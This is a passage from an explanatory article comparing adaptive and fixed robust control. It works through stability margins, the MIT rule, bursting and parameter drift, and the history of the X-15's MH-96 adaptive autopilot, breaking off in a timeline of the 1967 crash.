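# Adaptive versus fixed robust control for systems that learn online

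## How does an adaptive controller differ from a fixed robust one?

Adaptive control and robust control are branches of control engineering, which is used to design autopilots, motor drives and automatic regulators for chemical processes. Both are used when the engineer does not know exactly how a machine will respond to commands, or knows that its response will change. An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during operation, using measurements of how the machine responds. A fixed robust controller keeps constant parameters, which the engineer chose in advance to work for every machine in a stated range. Engineers have disagreed since the 1950s about which is safer. Developers of AI models now face a related choice between freezing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) at release and continuing to update them with data collected during use.

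### Feedback, gain and stability

In control engineering, the plant is the system being controlled, such as an aircraft, a motor or a chemical process. In a feedback loop, a controller measures the plant's output, compares it with the desired value and acts on the difference, called the error. The action changes the output, which the controller then measures again. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes an early engineering example, the centrifugal governor of the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. The throttle opens again when the engine slows and the balls drop back. This keeps the engine's speed nearly constant as the load changes, without anyone having to measure the load.

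The gain is the number by which a controller multiplies the error to set its output. A heater controller with a gain of 100 watts per degree supplies 300 watts when the room is three degrees too cold. A higher gain usually corrects errors faster and makes the loop less sensitive to what the engineer does not know about the plant.

Åström and Murray warn that feedback can also create oscillations or runaway behaviour in a plant that had neither. The usual cause is delay. If a correction takes effect late, the controller is still pushing after the error has gone, so the output overshoots and the controller pushes it back the other way. The loop is stable if these swings shrink and unstable if they grow, and raising the gain tends to make a stable loop unstable.

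No model of a plant is exact, so a loop that is only just stable on paper may be unstable in practice. Engineers therefore want a stability margin, which is how much the loop's gain or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can rise. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take, measured in degrees of one oscillation cycle, and the delay margin is the extra lag in seconds. Åström and Murray consider a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable.

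### An example plant

A small example shows where one fixed gain is enough and where it is not. The plant and all the figures for it are the author's own calculation. The plant obeys

dx/dt = x + bu,

where x is the deviation from the desired value, u is the controller's command and b is the control effectiveness, that is, how strongly a unit of command moves x. Without control, x multiplies by about 2.7 every second, rather as a pencil balanced on its point tips over faster the further it leans. The controller applies u = −kx, with k as its gain. Substituting gives dx/dt = (1 − bk)x, so on this model any gain with bk above 1 stabilises the plant, and more gain is always better.

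Real actuators do not respond at once. Suppose that the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, say an amplifier and then a hydraulic piston, and that the engineer's model leaves both out. Engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. The motions of the real loop are combinations of terms that grow or decay as e^(st), where s is a root of

(s − 1)(0.1s + 1)² + bk = 0.

Multiplying out, and then multiplying through by 100, gives

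s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(bk − 1) = 0.

The loop is stable when every root has a negative real part. Edward Routh's 1876 test can check this without solving the equation. A cubic s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀ passes if all three coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ is greater than a₀. Here a₀ = 100(bk − 1), which is positive only if bk is greater than 1. The second condition is 19 × 80 > 100(bk − 1), so bk must also be less than 16.2.

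The stable range runs from 1 to 16.2. Below 1, the controller is too weak to stop x from growing. Above 16.2, the plant oscillates with growing swings, at about 1.4 cycles per second near the limit. The simple model predicts only the lower limit.

### One gain, a table of gains, or a gain that adjusts itself

Suppose the engineer knows only that b lies between 1 and 10. The simplest fixed robust design uses a single gain for every b in that range. With k = 1.3, bk lies between 1.3 and 13, which is within the stable range, so the controller doesn't need to estimate b.

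The fixed controller works, but not well at either end of the range. At b = 1 the plant is sluggish, and a deviation takes 2.4 seconds to shrink to 37 per cent of its size. At b = 10 the plant rings, and the oscillation takes more than three full swings to shrink by as much. The gain margin there is only about 1.25 and the phase margin about 6 degrees, so an additional delay of 13 milliseconds would make the loop unstable. Changing k hardly helps, since even the best balance, k = 1.27, leaves a gain margin of only 1.27 in each direction. With a gain margin of two in each direction, a fixed controller can cover only a fourfold range of b.

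If b can vary from 1 to 20, no single proportional gain works, because the weakest plant needs k above 1 and the strongest needs k below 0.81. A proportional controller therefore has to change its gain to cover the whole range. A fixed controller that also responds to how fast x is changing can handle a somewhat wider range of b than a fixed proportional one, and robust design theory deals with how much wider.

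One way to change the controller is gain scheduling, which Bernhardsson and Åström's lecture slides *Adaptive Control* describe as measuring a variable that correlates well with the plant's variation and adjusting the controller's parameters to match. If b follows airspeed, for example, the engineer can compute a table in advance that sets k = 4/b at each airspeed. This keeps bk at 4, with a factor of about four to spare on both sides. Even a table with two entries, k = 1.9 for b below 4.5 and k = 0.42 above it, covers the twentyfold range with a factor of nearly 1.9 to spare.

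Gain scheduling has two limitations. First, stability at every entry in the table does not by itself guarantee stability during a fast change from one entry to another. In the version Åström and Murray describe, the engineer designs a separate linear controller for each operating condition, assuming that the condition is constant or changes slowly. Second, a schedule includes no check on its own results. If damage to a control surface halves b while the airspeed stays the same, the table still supplies the gain for an undamaged aircraft.

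Adaptation closes that gap by using the plant's actual response. In a later set of slides also titled *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2020) distinguishes scheduling, which relies on direct measurement of environmental parameters, from adaptation, which continuously adjusts the controller using the loop's regular signals. An adaptive system thus has two loops, the ordinary feedback loop and a second one that changes the first one's parameters.

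Engineers have built the second loop in two main ways. Direct adaptation adjusts the gains from observed performance without estimating the plant. In a common version, the designer supplies a reference model, which simulates the ideal response, and the controller changes its gains to shrink the difference between the model's output and the plant's. Indirect adaptation first estimates the plant and then redesigns the controller, usually as if the estimate were exact. Rudolf Kalman proposed an indirect scheme in 1958 that would re-estimate the plant's parameters at every sampling instant and then compute the control law that settled fastest after a step change. He had a small special-purpose computer built for it, partly digital and partly analogue, but according to Åström the regulator never worked. Lund University's self-tuning regulator of 1973 needed about 35 lines of code and was later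 used in industry.

In the example, an indirect controller would estimate b from records of x and u and set k to 4 divided by the estimate. But k becomes enormous if the estimate passes close to zero, and Åström calls dividing by such an estimate "very bad". If the plant's own growth rate a (here 1) is also unknown, then while k stays constant the controller can determine only a − bk from the records. A weak plant (small b) that grows slowly can therefore produce the same records as a strong plant that grows fast.

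The simplest direct law avoids estimation altogether. It lets the gain grow in proportion to the square of the measured output:

dk/dt = γx²,

where the constant γ sets the speed. While x is large, k rises quickly; as x dies away, k levels off. *Distributed adaptive stabilization* (2021) credits early work on gain-updating laws of this sort to Byrnes and Willems. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a short proof that it works for any plant dx/dt = ax + bu with b positive, whatever the values of a and b. With γ = 1, the rate of change of x² is 2(a − bk)x², and x² is itself the rate at which k grows. Integrating from the starting values x₀ and k₀ gives

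x² = x₀² + 2a(k − k₀) − b(k² − k₀²).

The left side cannot be negative. If k grew large enough, the k² term would outweigh the other terms on the right and make that side negative, so k must stay bounded. The total growth of k equals the accumulated x², so the accumulated x² is also finite, and x must decay to zero.

The formula also gives the final gain. For the example plant without its lags, starting from x = 1 and k = 0, k settles at 2.41 when b = 1 and at 0.28 when b = 20, so bk is 2.4 and 5.6 respectively. The same rule finds suitable gains across the twentyfold range of b, which no constant k could handle, without a table or a measurement of b. However, the proof leaves out the lags, and since k can only rise, a large initial deviation or a persistent disturbance can push it past the upper limit.

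The law does require the sign of b, because a controller that pushes the plant the wrong way does more harm as its gain grows. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no adaptive controller could stabilise such a plant without this information. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved the conjecture the same year, according to the University of Illinois lecture notes *Adaptive Control*.

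### Why aircraft prompted the idea

In flight, the example's variable b corresponds to the force that an elevator or rudder produces at a given angle. This force depends on air density and on the square of airspeed, so doubling the speed at the same altitude roughly quadruples it, and climbing into thinner air reduces it. The range of forces widened as aircraft flew faster and higher. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the first adaptive controllers to this problem, in which constant gains could confine a high-performance aircraft to a small part of the speeds and altitudes it could otherwise reach.

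Most supersonic aircraft in service at the end of the 1950s used gain scheduling, in which autopilot settings followed measurements of the surrounding air. Philip Gregory, a US Air Force lieutenant working on flight control, described the drawbacks of this method in *Self-Adaptive Flight-Control Studies Applicable to Dyna-Soar*. Engineers needed accurate aerodynamic data for the whole range of flight, and the aircraft had to be able to measure the air at every flight condition. The schedule took a long time to compute and needed flight tests to confirm it. A later change to the airframe, such as a larger tail, meant more testing and adjustment.

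This procedure would not have worked for Dyna-Soar, a glider that the Air Force planned to launch by rocket to the edge of space. It had to perform satisfactorily on its first flight and pass through regions where no air data were available. Heating might also alter its structure in ways that engineers could not easily predict. Its controller could not change settings by the clock, as a missile autopilot could, because a piloted glider had no fixed flight profile.

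In 1956 the Air Force's research command began a programme to find autopilots that would adjust themselves from their own measured performance, without air data. By January 1959 there was enough work to fill a two-day symposium, recorded in Gregory (1959), *Proceedings Of The Self Adaptive Flight Control Systems Symposium*. H. Schuck of Honeywell explained the company's design there, in a passage that Åström reproduces. Schuck argued that if the gain is high enough, the aircraft will follow a model of the desired response whatever the elevator's effectiveness, "so long as it is finite and has the right direction". This is the example's condition that b be positive. Schuck also said that an ordinary linear loop cannot have so high a gain and remain stable.

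Honeywell's controller found its upper gain limit by raising the gain until the hydraulic actuator began a small, steady oscillation, called a limit cycle. It then held the gain near that point. Gregory reported that Air Force pilots who flew such a system on an F-101 fighter rated its performance excellent and could not feel the oscillation. This evidence was encouraging, but it came from one aircraft and was reported by a supporter of the programme.

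### The two promises

Adaptive control is meant to let engineers succeed with less prior knowledge. Gregory argued that a self-adaptive autopilot would tolerate larger errors in the aerodynamic data, need less redesign and testing after a change to the aircraft, and make up for ageing or failed components by raising the gain of those that remained. A gain schedule can compensate only for changes that its designers foresaw and its sensors detect.

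Engineers can check the behaviour of a fixed design before the system runs. The Routh test covers every b from 1 to 10 in two lines of arithmetic, and anyone can repeat it. Gain schedules share much of this advantage because their entries are set in advance. According to *L1 adaptive control*, certification of flight control laws for airliners relies on gain and phase margins computed at all operating points of a gain-scheduled controller. The article promotes an adaptive method and criticizes this process for its cost, since engineers must repeat all of it for each aircraft and the expense grows with the system's complexity.

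That procedure does not work for an adaptive loop, because the gain changes over time and multiplies another changing quantity. This makes the loop nonlinear even when the plant is linear, so the Routh test no longer determines whether it is stable. The gain also depends on the loop's history. Under the simple law above, two identical plants that start from different deviations end up with different gains, so an inspector who knows the plant and the adaptive law still does not know what gain the controller will have an hour later.

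Both guarantees depend on assumptions. The guarantee for k = 1.3 holds only if b stays below 20 and the real lags are no longer than the engineer assumed. The proof for the adaptive law does not require knowing the size of b, but it assumes that the engineer has the sign of b right and that the plant has no lags. The choice between the two controllers depends partly on which assumptions the engineer is more likely to get wrong.

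## Why did early adaptive controllers become unstable?

Engineers built and flew adaptive controllers well before they could prove much about them. Åström calls 1950 to 1970 the "brave period", when designers put their ideas together and flight-tested them without analysis. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, argues that practitioners had good reason to distrust the results. The failures he reviews include a tuning rule that failed unpredictably, sudden bursts of instability in adaptive loops, and models that fitted the data but were a poor guide to the next redesign. Slow drift of the controller's parameters could do similar damage. In the examples that follow, a sensible fixed setting would have kept the plant stable, but the second loop moved the parameters to a bad value or moved them too fast.

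### The MIT rule

Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the MIT rule to work that Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958. The rule adjusts a controller parameter θ to shrink the error e, which is the plant's output y minus the reference model's output yₘ. It does this by gradient descent on e², so that θ always moves in the direction that would reduce the squared error:

dθ/dt = −g e (∂e/∂θ).

The constant g, the adaptation gain, sets the speed. The derivative ∂e/∂θ measures how much the error would change if θ were slightly larger.

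The simplest use of the rule is to correct for one unknown number. Take a plant with the transfer function kₚ/(s² + as + b), which is shorthand for

d²y/dt² + a dy/dt + by = kₚu.

Here a and b describe the plant's damping and stiffness, and have nothing to do with the a and b of the earlier example plant. The engineer knows both but not kₚ, only that it is positive. The controller multiplies the command R by θ, so u = θR. The reference model has the same dynamics as the plant, scaled so that its output settles at kₘR. Because the dynamics match, ∂e/∂θ is proportional to yₘ, and the rule becomes

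dθ/dt = −g e yₘ,

with the constant of proportionality absorbed into g.

Suppose the command stays at R long enough for the model to settle. The rule then adds up the error over time, multiplied by −g kₘR, and the resulting θ acts on the plant through R. This is itself a feedback loop, and its motions depend on the roots of

s³ + as² + bs + g kₘkₚR² = 0.

By the Routh test, the loop is stable only if g kₘkₚR² is less than ab. If this product exceeds ab, θ and y oscillate with growing amplitude.

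With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and kₘ = kₚ = 1, the limit ab is 2. When R = 1, the left side is 0.5, and any disturbance of θ shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial size in about 4.6 seconds. When R = 3, the left side is 4.5, and the swings in θ grow by a factor of about 2.4 in every cycle of 4.6 seconds. The plant, the model and the rule are the same in both cases, so the larger command alone makes the loop unstable.

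The command enters the adaptation loop twice, once where it multiplies θ and again through yₘ, so tripling R multiplies the loop's gain by nine. In an ordinary linear loop, the size of the command has no effect on stability, so an engineer used to fixed controllers would have had no reason to suspect that a larger command could cause instability.

The gradient rule can make θ overshoot even though it always moves θ downhill, because the derivative ∂e/∂θ describes the effect of a constant θ after the plant has responded. While θ is moving, the error still reflects earlier values of θ, so by the time the output reaches its target, θ has already gone too far. Annaswamy and Fradkov give the same reason in general terms, saying that the rule can become unstable when there is enough phase lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter.

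Test flights of MIT's model-reference system on an F-101A fighter began in the summer of 1961, according to lecture slides from Lund University. Testing was probably a poor safeguard for such a rule, because a loop with the numbers above would pass every trial with commands below 2 and fail on the first sustained command greater than 2.

### Slow adaptation and averaging

Lowering g helps keep the loop stable, and in the example any g below 0.22 is enough at R = 3. But a lower g also slows adaptation, especially for small commands, again because the adaptation rate depends on R². With g = 0.2 and R = 0.1, θ takes about 500 seconds to correct 63 per cent of its error.

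A small g also makes the loop easier to analyse, because the plant responds in seconds while θ takes minutes to change. Mareels (1986), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Control*, describes a method called averaging that uses this difference in speed. The analyst first holds θ fixed and works out how the plant behaves, then averages the adaptive law over that behaviour to find how θ slowly changes.

Averaging shows that slow adaptation does not always prevent instability. Suppose the command is a sine wave and the real plant contains lags that the reference model lacks. The rule multiplies yₘ by the error, and whether θ settles depends on the average product of yₘ and the plant's response. This average is positive when the two waves are less than a quarter of a cycle apart, and θ then moves towards its correct value. An extra lag of between a quarter and three quarters of a cycle makes the average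 negative, so θ moves away from that value, and reducing g only slows this movement.

Two unmodelled lags of 0.1 seconds each, the same as in the example plant, add a quarter-cycle of delay at 10 radians per second, or 1.6 cycles per second. Commands faster than that make the controller adjust θ in the wrong direction. *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation* (Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly, 1985) proves a criterion for mixtures of frequencies. Roughly, it multiplies the power at each frequency by the real part of the unmodelled response at that frequency, and the sum must be positive. With these two lags, a component at 0.3 cycles per second contributes 0.89 per unit of power in yₘ, and one at 3.2 cycles per second contributes −0.12. The fast component therefore needs more than seven times the power of the slow one before θ diverges. Smooth commands are unlikely to reach that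 ratio, but a loop with a lot of vibration might.

The criterion also assumes that the plant is stable when the parameters are held constant. It therefore covers a controller that follows gradual changes in a stable system, but not one that must find a stabilising gain quickly, as an autopilot may have to after damage.

Fast adaptation removes the separation of time scales. Engineers choose a large adaptation gain to reduce tracking error quickly, but Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic note in *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation* that a large gain produces high-frequency oscillations. These can excite unmodelled dynamics and make the loop unstable. The adaptation gain therefore has an upper limit that depends on the unmodelled dynamics, which are the part of the plant the engineer knows least about.

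### Bursting

An adaptive loop can also become unstable suddenly and temporarily after working well for a long time. Engineers call this a burst. It usually happens because a well-controlled plant produces very little information about itself.

Take the earlier example plant, dx/dt = ax + bu, with both a and b equal to 1, and let the controller hold x at a constant non-zero value r. The controller knows neither parameter, so it estimates them as â and b̂. It then chooses the command that would bring x to r at a rate of 3 per second if the estimates were exact:

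u = −[(3 + â)x − 3r]/b̂.

The adaptive controller's feedback gain is k = (3 + â)/b̂, where â and b̂ are the estimated plant parameters. Correct estimates give k = 4, which is well within the range of 1 to 16.2 where the real loop, with its two lags, is stable.

Once x has settled at r, the command is constant at −r. The model then fits the data whenever âr − b̂r = 0, so the two estimates need only be equal. The controller can therefore learn only the ratio of a to b. The fit is perfect whether both estimates are 1, 0.5 or 0.2. Errors in the estimates don't show in the output either, because they cancel and x stays exactly at r in every case.

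When both estimates equal λ, the gain k is 1 + 3/λ, so it rises from 4 at λ = 1 to 7 at λ = 0.5 and 16 at λ = 0.2. Small amounts of noise move the estimates, and no error signal corrects drift along the line where they are equal. If both fall below about 0.197, k exceeds 16.2 and the plant begins to oscillate.

The oscillation makes x and u vary, and no longer in a fixed proportion, so the estimator can estimate a and b separately. The estimates return to useful values, k falls and the oscillation dies out. Once the plant is quiet, the estimates can drift again. Anderson analysed such behaviour in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985), two decades before his review. In a real machine, the oscillation may break something before the estimates improve.

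The condition that rules out this wandering is persistent excitation. Let w be the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, here x and u. The signals are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number δ such that, for every starting time t and every vector v of length one,

∫ (v·w)² dτ ≥ δ, with the integral running from t to t + T.

Each v is a direction in which the estimates could be wrong. The condition requires the signals to reveal an error in any direction within every time window while the system runs. In the example, w is (r, −r), and the direction in which both estimates change equally is (1, 1)/√2. Their inner product is zero, so no δ satisfies the condition.

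Engineers grade signals by order, the number of parameters a signal can identify. Åström shows that a constant has order one and a sine wave order two. This fits the example, where a constant set-point determined one number, the ratio. Many controllers, however, are meant to keep a plant at a constant set-point. The usual remedy is to inject a probing signal, but this disturbs the quantity the controller is supposed to hold steady. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) proposes letting the probe fade as the estimates improve, and warns that if it fades before they have converged, they cannot converge afterwards.

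According to *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997), very little noise is needed to cause a burst. In the proof, the measurements equal w·θ* plus a disturbance no larger than δ, where w is the signal vector and θ* is the true parameter vector. Pick any wrong vector θ₀. While the signals are weak enough, w·(θ₀ − θ*) is smaller than δ, so a permitted disturbance can equal it exactly and make the measurements equal w·θ₀. These are noise-free data for θ₀, so an estimator that finds the right answer from noise-free data must converge to θ₀. When a strong signal later arrives in the direction of θ₀ − θ*, the prediction error is the strength of that signal times the distance between the two vectors, regardless of the size of the disturbance. In Tsakalis's simulated example, a smaller disturbance gives the same kind of burst after a longer wait.

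That simulation alternated between two phases on a plant that adds up its input. For 85 time units the command was weak, and a small disturbance acted like stabilising feedback of −5. The ideal feedback was −1, so the controller learned +4 to offset the excess. Without the disturbance, feedback of +4 pushes the plant away from its target. For the next 15 time units the disturbance was absent and the command was strong. The output burst at the start of the strong phases, and the bursts did not die out with repetition. Tsakalis designed the disturbance to mislead the controller, so the result shows that such bursts can happen but not how often they would.

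He also describes a burst that needs no disturbance. If the plant's true parameters change during a quiet period, the estimator cannot detect the change, and the burst comes when activity resumes. An aircraft that burns fuel through a long, steady cruise and then manoeuvres would be an example.

Bursts can arise even with a single adjustable parameter. Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* considers a plant with a constant offset c that the controller's model omits. The loop has an equilibrium at which the output equals the set-point, because an error in the parameter compensates for the offset. With a set-point of 1 and Åström's choice of constants, that equilibrium is stable at c = 0.9 and unstable above about 0.95. Above that value, the output swings widely away from the set-point, the swings pull the parameter back, and the cycle repeats. Sensor noise can also cause instability,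 because adaptation feeds it into the controller's parameters. In Åström's simplest case, the average value of the noisy parameter would stabilise the loop with a comfortable margin, but the variance of the output grows without limit once the noise is strong enough.

By the averaging criterion above, even persistently exciting signals can make the parameters diverge if too much of their power lies at the wrong frequencies.

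### Parameter drift

Some adaptive laws, such as the simple law dk/dt = γx² from the previous section, can only raise the gain. Suppose this law controls the example plant with γ = 1 and b = 1, and an earlier deviation has left k at 5. That is a good setting, less than a third of the limit of 16.2.

Wind, vibration or sensor noise will keep the measured output from being exactly zero. Suppose its mean square stays at 0.001, a typical deviation of about 3 per cent of one unit. The gain then rises by 0.001 per second on average. It is 11.2 below the limit, so it reaches the limit after 11,200 seconds, or a little over three hours. The measurements in that time add no information about the plant, but the gain still rises because the law cannot distinguish a deviation that calls for more gain from noise that more gain will not remove.

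In practice the loop would become unstable somewhat sooner, because the plant rings more as k approaches the limit and the ringing adds to x². Beyond the limit the oscillation grows, k rises even faster, and the loop moves further from stability. A bursting controller may recover because its estimates can move in both directions, but this controller cannot recover because k can only rise.

Noise is not even necessary. Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, simulated this law on an unstable plant with a fast unmodelled component, without any outside disturbance. The plant's growth rate was 4, and with a fast time constant of 0.05 any fixed gain between 4 and 16 would have stabilised it. Starting from a gain of 3 and an output of 1, with γ = 5, the adaptive controller succeeded. It failed, with the output growing without limit, after any one of the following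 changes:

| Quantity changed | Value that worked | Value that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial output | 1 | 2.4 |
| Time constant of the unmodelled part | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Adaptation rate γ | 5 | 30 |

The margins in at least the first two rows are small by the standards of fixed design. The proof for the ideal plant sets no limit on any of the three quantities. The same work also tested a model-following version of the controller with a small decay term added. It followed a sine-wave command of amplitude 3 closely, but its error grew without limit when the amplitude rose to 15 or when the frequency rose fivefold. As with the MIT rule, the loop's stability depends partly on the command.

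Drift also occurs in hardware. In *Performance-based Adaptation Termination for Preventing Parameter Drift in Adaptive Vibration Suppression*, Paredes Salazar and Goel (2026) clamped one end of a half-metre aluminium strip and shook it at 20 cycles per second. A laser measured the movement of the free end, and a second shaker, under adaptive control, worked to cancel it. The controller suppressed the vibration but kept adapting, and its coefficients then drifted and the vibration returned. In the worst case, the loop became unstable.

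The controller had 30 adjustable coefficients, but a single sine wave is persistently exciting only of order two, so most combinations of coefficients were free to move. In a comparison run, the controller froze its coefficients once the vibration had stayed small for a set time, and the beam stayed quiet. This is good evidence that continued adaptation caused the instability. However, the experiment used one beam and one frequency, and the accompanying simulation used settings chosen to encourage drift.

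Newer controllers with many more parameters have the same weakness. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) notes that a network's weights can drift indefinitely while the tracking error stays bounded. Monitoring the error will therefore not reveal the drift until late.

### Models that fit only the present controller

In the bursting example, the estimator lacked information. An indirect adaptive controller, which redesigns itself from an estimated model, may also become unstable when data are plentiful and the model fits them very well. The model is fitted to the plant's behavior under the old controller, but the redesign depends on how the plant will behave under the new one. Anderson explains in a review that an identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a controller change based on that model may introduce instability.

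Two pairs of plants, again with the author's own figures, show how this happens. The controller applies u = K(r − y), with gain K. In the first pair, one plant is 1/(s + 1), which settles by itself with a time constant of one second, and the other is identical except for a 20-millisecond delay. With K = 1, both outputs rise to 0.5 after a unit step in r and never differ by more than 0.02. Ordinary measurement noise could hide that difference, so an identification routine would reasonably choose the simpler model, without the delay.

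The simple model is stable however high the gain, and it predicts a response about fifty times faster at K = 100. The plant without the delay does respond that fast. The plant with the delay is stable only up to a gain of about 79. At K = 100 it oscillates at 13 cycles per second, and the swings double in size every 0.08 seconds.

The opposite error is also possible, because strong feedback can hide whether a plant is stable. For example, 1/(s + 1) is stable, but 1/(s − 1) runs away when left alone. At K = 100 the two are almost indistinguishable, with one settling at 0.99 and the other at 1.01, both with a time constant of about 10 milliseconds. If the next redesign lowers the gain to 1, perhaps to reduce actuator wear, the first plant settles at 0.5, while the output of the second climbs for as long as the command lasts.

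A model that is accurate at one gain can be badly wrong at another, and no amount of data from the first gain will show whether it is. A human engineer might raise the gain from 1 to 2, look at the response, and continue from there, but an algorithm that treats its current model as exact has nothing to limit the size of its steps and may go directly to 100.

Feedback can also corrupt the data. If a load on the plant, such as a gust, is the only disturbance to the loop, every movement of u is the controller's reaction to y. Åström shows that fitting a model relating u to y then recovers the negative inverse of the controller instead of the plant. If a command signal is the only source of movement, the same fit does recover the plant.

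### Bounded signals and destructive transients

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several adaptive schemes keep every signal bounded and eventually achieve their goal if the plant matches the model's assumptions. Mareels, whose doctoral work Anderson co-supervised, calls this result formidable but unsatisfactory in practice. It reveals very little about the transient response because it doesn't specify how large the bound is. He adds that rounding errors in a computer or noise in a sensor may be enough to cause bursts that are bounded but unacceptably large.

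Tsakalis points out that guarantees about the average error have a similar gap, because they allow brief, large errors. An error of 10 units lasting one second in every 10,000 contributes only 0.1 to the root-mean-square error, but an aircraft would still experience the full 10 units during that second.

Even with a correct stability proof, the simple law can let x grow very large. For the example plant without its lags, with b = 1 and starting from x = 1 and k = 0, repeating the previous section's calculation for any γ gives a maximum x² of 1 + 1/γ. With γ = 1, the deviation peaks at 1.4. With γ = 0.0001, which someone might choose to keep adaptation slow and careful, it peaks at 100 before decaying to zero. The proof covers both cases, but if the actuator can supply at most 50 units of command, the plant is lost once x passes 50, because x then grows faster than the actuator can reduce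 it.

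## Did the adaptive controller cause the X-15 crash of 1967?

The best-known accident in adaptive control also involved an actuator that could not keep up with its commands. On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams of the US Air Force was flying the X-15-3, a rocket-powered research aircraft, when it entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The aircraft came out of the spin, but then pitched violently up and down and broke apart, killing Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues call it the only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014).

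Adaptation contributed to the accident, probably at two separate points in the flight. It could not have caused the crash alone, and the published analyses differ on how much it contributed.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

NASA had three X-15s. Two had dampers with fixed gains that the pilot could select. The third had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller, originally developed for Dyna-Soar. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 worked. The pilot moved the stick to request a rate of rotation. A simple reference model smoothed the request, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller subtracted the aircraft's measured rate from the model's, multiplied the difference by a gain and moved the tail surfaces accordingly.

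A second loop adjusted the gain, on the same principle as the Honeywell system that Air Force pilots had flown on the F-101. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a 1970 account by Thompson and Welsh from NASA's Flight Research Center, describes how this loop worked. A filter picked out oscillations near the natural frequency of the loop that drove the tail surfaces, and a circuit converted them into a steady voltage proportional to their size. A motor raised the gain when the voltage was below a fixed reference and lowered it when the voltage was above. In theory, this kept the gain close to its critical value, at which the loop is on the verge of instability.

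For the earlier example plant, a controller of this kind would hold k near 16.2/b. The drawback is a small gain margin, which Thompson and Welsh describe as nearly zero by design.

High gain could also make the airframe resonate. Late in development, even the much weaker fixed-gain system made the horizontal tail surfaces resonate in flight. The MH-96 would have made this worse, so engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks signals near the structure's resonant frequency. The filter added phase lag, which caused limit cycles. NASA reports that the engineers found an acceptable compromise only after letting more of the structural frequencies through and lowering the whole range of permitted gains.

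The tail's hydraulic actuators could move its two surfaces at no more than 26 degrees per second. The surfaces moved together to control pitch and in opposite directions to control roll, so a large pitch command could use up the movement needed for roll.

### What the flight record showed

The MH-96 first flew on the X-15 in December 1961 and made 65 flights, reaching 354,200 feet. In most phases of flight, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system. With fixed gains, the damping ratio, which measures how quickly oscillations die out, varied with flight conditions but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable air pressures. The MH-96 held it near 0.5. Pilots considered the aircraft fully damped at either value, although each swing is about 14 per cent as large as the previous one at 0.3 and about 3 per cent at 0.5.

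The MH-96 was clearly better than fixed-gain control in thin air. During reentry, its higher gain removed most of the aircraft's oscillation before the air thickened, while the fixed-gain aircraft were often still oscillating when the heavy deceleration began. Pilots could not easily damp the oscillation by hand because its frequency kept changing, and a badly timed correction made it worse.

In the NASA report, a pilot calls the MH-96 aircraft "vastly superior" outside the atmosphere and during entry. However, the reasons given for its superiority outside the atmosphere are automatic attitude hold, rotation-rate commands and a well-designed hand controller, none of which requires adaptation. Thompson and Welsh point out that a fixed-gain system could include the same automatic functions. They conclude that adaptation did not substantially improve handling, even over the X-15's range of speed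 and altitude.

Adaptation delivered some of what Gregory had promised. When a duplicate channel failed, the remaining one could raise its gain, and eight electronic component failures had no effect on performance in flight. In a simulator, engineers altered the aircraft's stability until a pilot could not control it unaided, and the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling. A fixed design might have managed this too, but the original one did not undergo the same simulator test.

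The gain changer worked less well. NASA found that the system did not operate near its critical gain most of the time. Electrical noise, turbulence, structural vibration and the pilot's stick movements all contained some of the frequency that the filter detected, so they drove the gain down. This seldom mattered in the atmosphere, where handling was acceptable even at minimum gain. The MH-96 had fixed-gain channels in parallel with the adaptive ones, which set this minimum and were in effect a fixed controller good enough for emergency use throughout the flight range.

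Gains above the critical value were more dangerous. The X-15's control linkages had a lot of lost motion, meaning that a small movement at one end produced none at the other. When the aircraft was quiet, the oscillation that should have limited the gain could not develop, and the gain rose too far. A larger disturbance then took up the slack, closed the loop and caused brief shaking. As in the bursting described earlier, the adaptive loop got too little information while the plant was quiet. Honeywell's engineers reduced the shaking by slowing the servos and making the gain fall faster, but the gain could still exceed its critical value.

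On two flights before the accident, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. According to NASA's record, one of these episodes began with a modest pitch command and some roll. The pitch gain was at its maximum, far above the critical value, so even this input saturated the electronics. The tail surfaces then used all their available movement for pitch, leaving none for roll.

The accident rate alone is weak evidence about adaptation. One of the programme's 199 flights ended in a fatal accident. If every flight had carried the same risk, the chance of that accident happening on one of the 65 MH-96 flights would still have been one in three. The two earlier incidents are better evidence because they show the mechanism.

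### The flight of 15 November 1967

According to *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, Adams was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. One used a motor-driven probe in a wingtip pod, which had not flown at high altitude before.

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 min 0 s | The probe's motor begins arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system |
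| 1 min 21 s | Adams reports computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 1 min 27 s | He switches the attitude display to its precision mode |
| 1 min 33 s | He begins a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, banks too far, and the nose starts to drift right |
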